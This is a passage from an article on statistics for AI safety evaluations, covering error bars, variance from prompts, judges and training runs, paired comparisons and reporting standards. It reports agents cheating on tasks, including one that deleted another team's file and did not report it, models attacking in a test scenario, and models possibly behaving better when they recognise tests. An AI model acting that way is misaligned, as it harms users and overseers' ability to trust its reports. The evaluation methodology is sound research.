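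| Model | Runs | Attack rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56 to 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27 to 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5 to 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5 to 10% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.4 to 2.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1 to 1.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | up to 0.6% |

These runs clearly distinguish Mythos 5 from GPT-6 Astra, and both from the other six models, but they don't distinguish Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the planned limit on turns.

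The last four models are also too close to rank. Opus 5 attacked in about 5 of 500 runs, and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. If the two had the same true rate, all five attacks would fall in the Opus 5 runs about 10% of the time. The intervals should be wider still for a claim about new scenarios, because the test has only 100. If repeated runs of the same scenario always had the same outcome, the upper bound on the attack rate for a model with no attacks would be 3%.

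Mythos 5's 60% rate also doesn't estimate how often it would attack in ordinary use. The starting summaries described earlier attempts as failures, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods.

More runs would not explain why the newer Anthropic models attacked less often. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs examined, while the newer models' reasoning mentioned it much more often. Their lower attack rates may reflect better alignment, better recognition of tests or both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not predict its behaviour on a real network.

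### Which of Gray Swan's cheating rates differ?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the 25 shares. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

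Faisal says that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs per model, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1%, so some scenarios probably have several variants, and 125 is best treated as a minimum.

The table shows the intervals that 125 independent runs would give. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

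| Model | Cheating rate | 95% interval with 125 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.1 to 4.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.2 to 4.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 1.8 to 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.4 to 14% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 13 to 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 42 to 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54 to 71% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra probably cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon on these scenarios, since in 125 runs it would cheat about once and Gemini 4 Neon about ten times. But 125 runs are too few to show that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than the Claude models, or that the Claude models cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon.

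Running the same scenarios more times could settle those comparisons for this test, but not for agents' work in general. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come almost entirely from one scenario, and replacing that scenario could remove the difference. Even the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could come from only three scenarios.

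Other tests of cheating have even fewer runs per model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges with three versions of the instructions, running each combination once, for a total of 1,518 runs. Across all models, the strictest warning against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Each rate comes from 506 runs, so the warning clearly worked on average.

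Kouremetis also reports that stronger instructions increased cheating in four models. With 23 runs per model and version, a single run changes a model's rate by 4.3 points, so a small increase could easily be due to chance. Under the strictest warning, 14 of the 22 models never passed a challenge by cheating, but with only 23 runs each, the upper bound on their rate of doing so is still 12%.

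## How many prompts, samples and training runs does a safety claim need?

The number of prompts, samples and training runs needed depends on what the claim covers. A claim about one fixed set of prompts needs only enough responses to each prompt. A claim about similar prompts in general needs hundreds or thousands of different prompts, and a claim about a training recipe needs several training runs.

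### The parts of the error

Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the usual starting point for error bars on language model tests. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. Its square, the variance, comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the sampling of answers. Safety tests often use a judge, which adds variance, and claims about a training recipe add variance from the choice of training run.

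Suppose a tester trains *R* models with the same recipe, samples *m* responses from each model to each of *n* prompts, and has *J* judges label every response. If the parts are independent, the variance of the measured refusal rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{n\,m\,R}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{R}$$

The first term reflects how much the probability of refusal differs between prompts. The second reflects how much the label varies between responses to the same prompt, including a judge's random errors. The third reflects how much judges differ in strictness, and the fourth reflects how much the average refusal rate differs between training runs. The table shows which terms each kind of repetition reduces.

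| Repetition | Choice of prompts | Sampling | Choice of judge | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | yes | yes | no | no |
| More responses per prompt | no | yes | no | no |
| More judges | no | no | yes | no |
| More training runs | no | yes | no | yes |

The number of samples *m* differs from the response budget *K* because here the tester averages the labels instead of looking for one success.

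The formula leaves out interactions, such as a judge that is lenient only about fiction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller version that includes many of them, and applies it to 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in strictness between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%, and random variation between repeated calls for less than 0.5%.

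In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that left out variation from the judges and the wording of the instructions were 53 to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings in the safety test would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of judgments. Three judges are also too few to measure differences between judges precisely.

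### Extra samples for a fixed set of prompts

The earlier example, in which a model refused each of 120 prompts out of 876 about half the time, shows the effect of extra samples. Suppose the model always refuses 700 of the other prompts and always answers the remaining 56, so its average refusal rate is 86.8%. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for one training run and a perfect judge.

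| Design | For these 876 prompts | For similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 876 prompts, one response each | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| 876 prompts, 20 responses each | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 17,520 prompts, one response each | does not apply | 0.26 |

Sampling 20 responses per prompt makes the estimate for these prompts much more precise, but it barely improves the estimate for other, similar prompts, because most of the error in that estimate comes from the choice of prompts. The last design uses the same number of responses as the second, but its standard error is about a quarter as large. Collecting at least three responses per prompt, as Larsen advises, therefore helps to label individual prompts but can't make up for a small test set.

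NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's 2026 guidance, distinguishes two targets, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Extra samples per prompt help more when the model's answers to most prompts vary from sample to sample. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are sampled.

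Prompts that resemble one another also contain less information than their number suggests. If prompts come in groups of *g* and the scores within a group have correlation *r*, then *n* prompts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With ten prompts per jailbreak template and a correlation of 0.5, a set of 1,000 prompts is worth only 182. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

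### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A tester who gives two models the same prompts should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose model A refuses 450 of 500 harmful prompts and model B refuses 430. If the tester treats these as two separate tests, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.05 points. The 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 8 points, so the models might be equally safe.

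Now suppose the tester looks at individual prompts and finds that only A refused 30 of them and only B refused 10. If *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are these shares, 6% and 2%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_A+q_B-(q_A-q_B)^2}{n}}$$

Pairing the results by prompt gives a standard error of 1.25 points and narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 6.5 points. It helps because many prompts are easy for both models or hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

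The same formula shows how many prompts a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{q_A+q_B-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the models disagree on 8% of prompts, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 385 prompts and a 2-point difference about 1,560. In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but 727 would be enough. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' scores, whereas their stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12.

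Both numbers exceed the size of most public AI safety data sets. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been statistically inconclusive if tested only on public data sets.

### How large is each kind of noise?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the first two parts of the error on more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the part from the choice of questions data noise and the part from sampling answers prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that would count as significant depended heavily on the analysis:

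| Analysis | One answer per question | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired scores | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging answers helps more after pairing because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. In most of Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. It was about a sixth when Wang compared two training runs of a programming model on SWE-bench Verified. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

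Wang also found a rule of thumb for results given only as an average. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the two models above, this formula gives 1.3 to 1.6 points, fairly close to the 1.25 calculated from individual prompts.

All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so these proportions may not apply to refusals. Most refusals stay the same when a tester resamples, which leaves less prediction noise to average away. Averaging can also make a tiny difference statistically significant, so a tester still has to decide how large a difference matters.

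Many papers estimate prediction noise by running the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. Wang shows that using the labels for individual questions gives a far better estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from whole-test scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. The question-level method works for sampling seeds but not for training seeds, because a new training run can change many answers together.

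A judge that prefers one model's style also distorts comparisons between models, though one that is equally harsh to both does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that adding judges reduces this error but adding prompts does not. On MT-Bench, two judges with 30 prompts were as reliable as one judge with 77. No number of prompts could bring a single judge up to the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8.

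### Three training runs instead of one

Adding prompts, samples or judges gives more information only about the checkpoints tested. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the standard error of a data recipe's average non-refusal rate was 3.44 points with one pretraining run and 1.99 points with three (3.44 divided by the square root of three), using one post-training seed per pretraining run.

Which stage of training a developer repeats also matters. If *S* is the number of post-training seeds for each of *R* pretraining runs, the training part of the variance becomes

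$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2}{R\,S}$$

The estimates in the second and fourth rows below come from splitting the variance behind the 3.44-point error between the two stages in the 32-to-19 ratio that Chang and colleagues found.

| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3 | about 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
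| 3 | 2 | about 1.8 |

Three post-training seeds are much cheaper than three pretraining runs, but they leave most of the error in place.

Three runs give a better average than one run but a poor estimate of the spread. A developer who estimates the standard error from three runs has to multiply it by 4.3, instead of 1.96, to get a 95% interval. With a standard error of 1.99 points, the margin is 8.6 points either way. Chang and colleagues could estimate the spread more precisely because they had 25 recipes.

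The spread between training runs also varies from one method to another. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), models trained with three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH500. The choice of 500 questions adds a standard error of only about 2 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test. But *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a spread of 0.3 points over three runs, no more than the spread from changing the sampling seed.

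These capability tests suggest that the right number of training runs depends on the method. A developer who can do only one run can still make a well-supported claim about the resulting checkpoint.

### Should a safety test be deterministic?

If a test is bit-identical, another laboratory can check the result exactly, and a developer can replay a failure to find its cause. Determinism also isolates the effect of a single change, because when the weights, prompts and order of operations are all fixed, any difference in the text must come from whatever the tester changed. Kaya's test of quantisation relied on this. The main practical drawback is that deterministic kernels can slow a server by a third or much more.

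The argument against this is that a repeated deterministic result is still a single draw. *Projected Distillation* notes that repeated deterministic tests have a standard deviation of zero, which doesn't show how precise the average is. Zero variation can also be an artefact of caching. When Anand first asked judges to score responses again, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

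Greedy decoding can also give a misleading refusal rate for a product that samples. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and the model refuses each prompt with 90% probability at temperature 1. A greedy test would measure a refusal rate of 100%, while one in ten of the product's responses would comply.

Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the variance per question is 1/12 from the choice of questions plus 1/6 from sampling, or 1/4 in total. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance from sampling disappears but the variance from the choice of questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging repeated samples of each question can no longer reduce it. Wang observed this pattern on CRUXEval, a programming test. The choice of questions contributed more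 variance than sampling at temperature 0.2 and less at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Fixing the sampling seed keeps the expected score correct, unlike lowering the temperature. But Wang calls both methods brittle because they remove noise only when the model is unchanged. After a small change to the weights, the same seed can produce quite different responses.

A tester can get most of the benefits of both sampling and greedy decoding by sampling at the product's temperature with many recorded seeds, using kernels that make each response repeatable. The average result then reflects the product's behavior, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce each response. Greedy decoding is still useful for debugging and for testing a single change.

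### What testers report now

Evaluation software has made error bars easy to calculate. Inspect, an open-source tool from AISI, has a built-in function for the standard error. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends running several trials per question, checking the judge against human labels, and reporting confidence intervals. It also warns that responses vary even at temperature zero. But the guide doesn't cover refusal tests, red-teaming, agents or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which are most of the safety tests that need such advice.

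Published results often omit basic settings. Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 results from leaderboards and other public sources and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. Of these groups, 93.9% had no recorded temperature and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun.

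Developers' own reports, which include system cards, were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outside testers' contained 16.6%. The database may be missing some settings that appear in the original documents. But the check did not cover seeds or hardware, so even a complete entry might not be enough for an exact rerun.

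### What a reader needs to rerun a test

A report on a safety test should state at least the following:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Temperature, other sampling limits and maximum response length | They determine which responses the model can give |
| Seeds for sampling, attack searches and training | Reusing one seed for every prompt can make errors move together |
| Samples per prompt, and how the tester combined them | An average, a majority vote and "any success" measure different things |
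| Response budget, including retries and restarts | Attack success rises with the number of attempts |
| Judge version, instructions, temperature and parsing rule | A different judge can multiply the score |
| Serving software and version, with GPU type and number | Kernels and default settings differ |
| Precision of the weights, arithmetic and cache | A quantised model is a different model |
| Batch setting, and whether the kernels are batch-invariant | It determines whether a response can be repeated exactly |

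A reader also needs the exact model version and the full prompt, including the system message and any inserted date. For a model behind an API, the tester often can't find out the last three items in the table, and should report the provider and the test dates instead.

The most useful addition is the full set of labeled responses, or as much of it as the tester can safely release. Readers can then make paired comparisons, apply another judge and calculate the error for a different kind of claim without running the model again.
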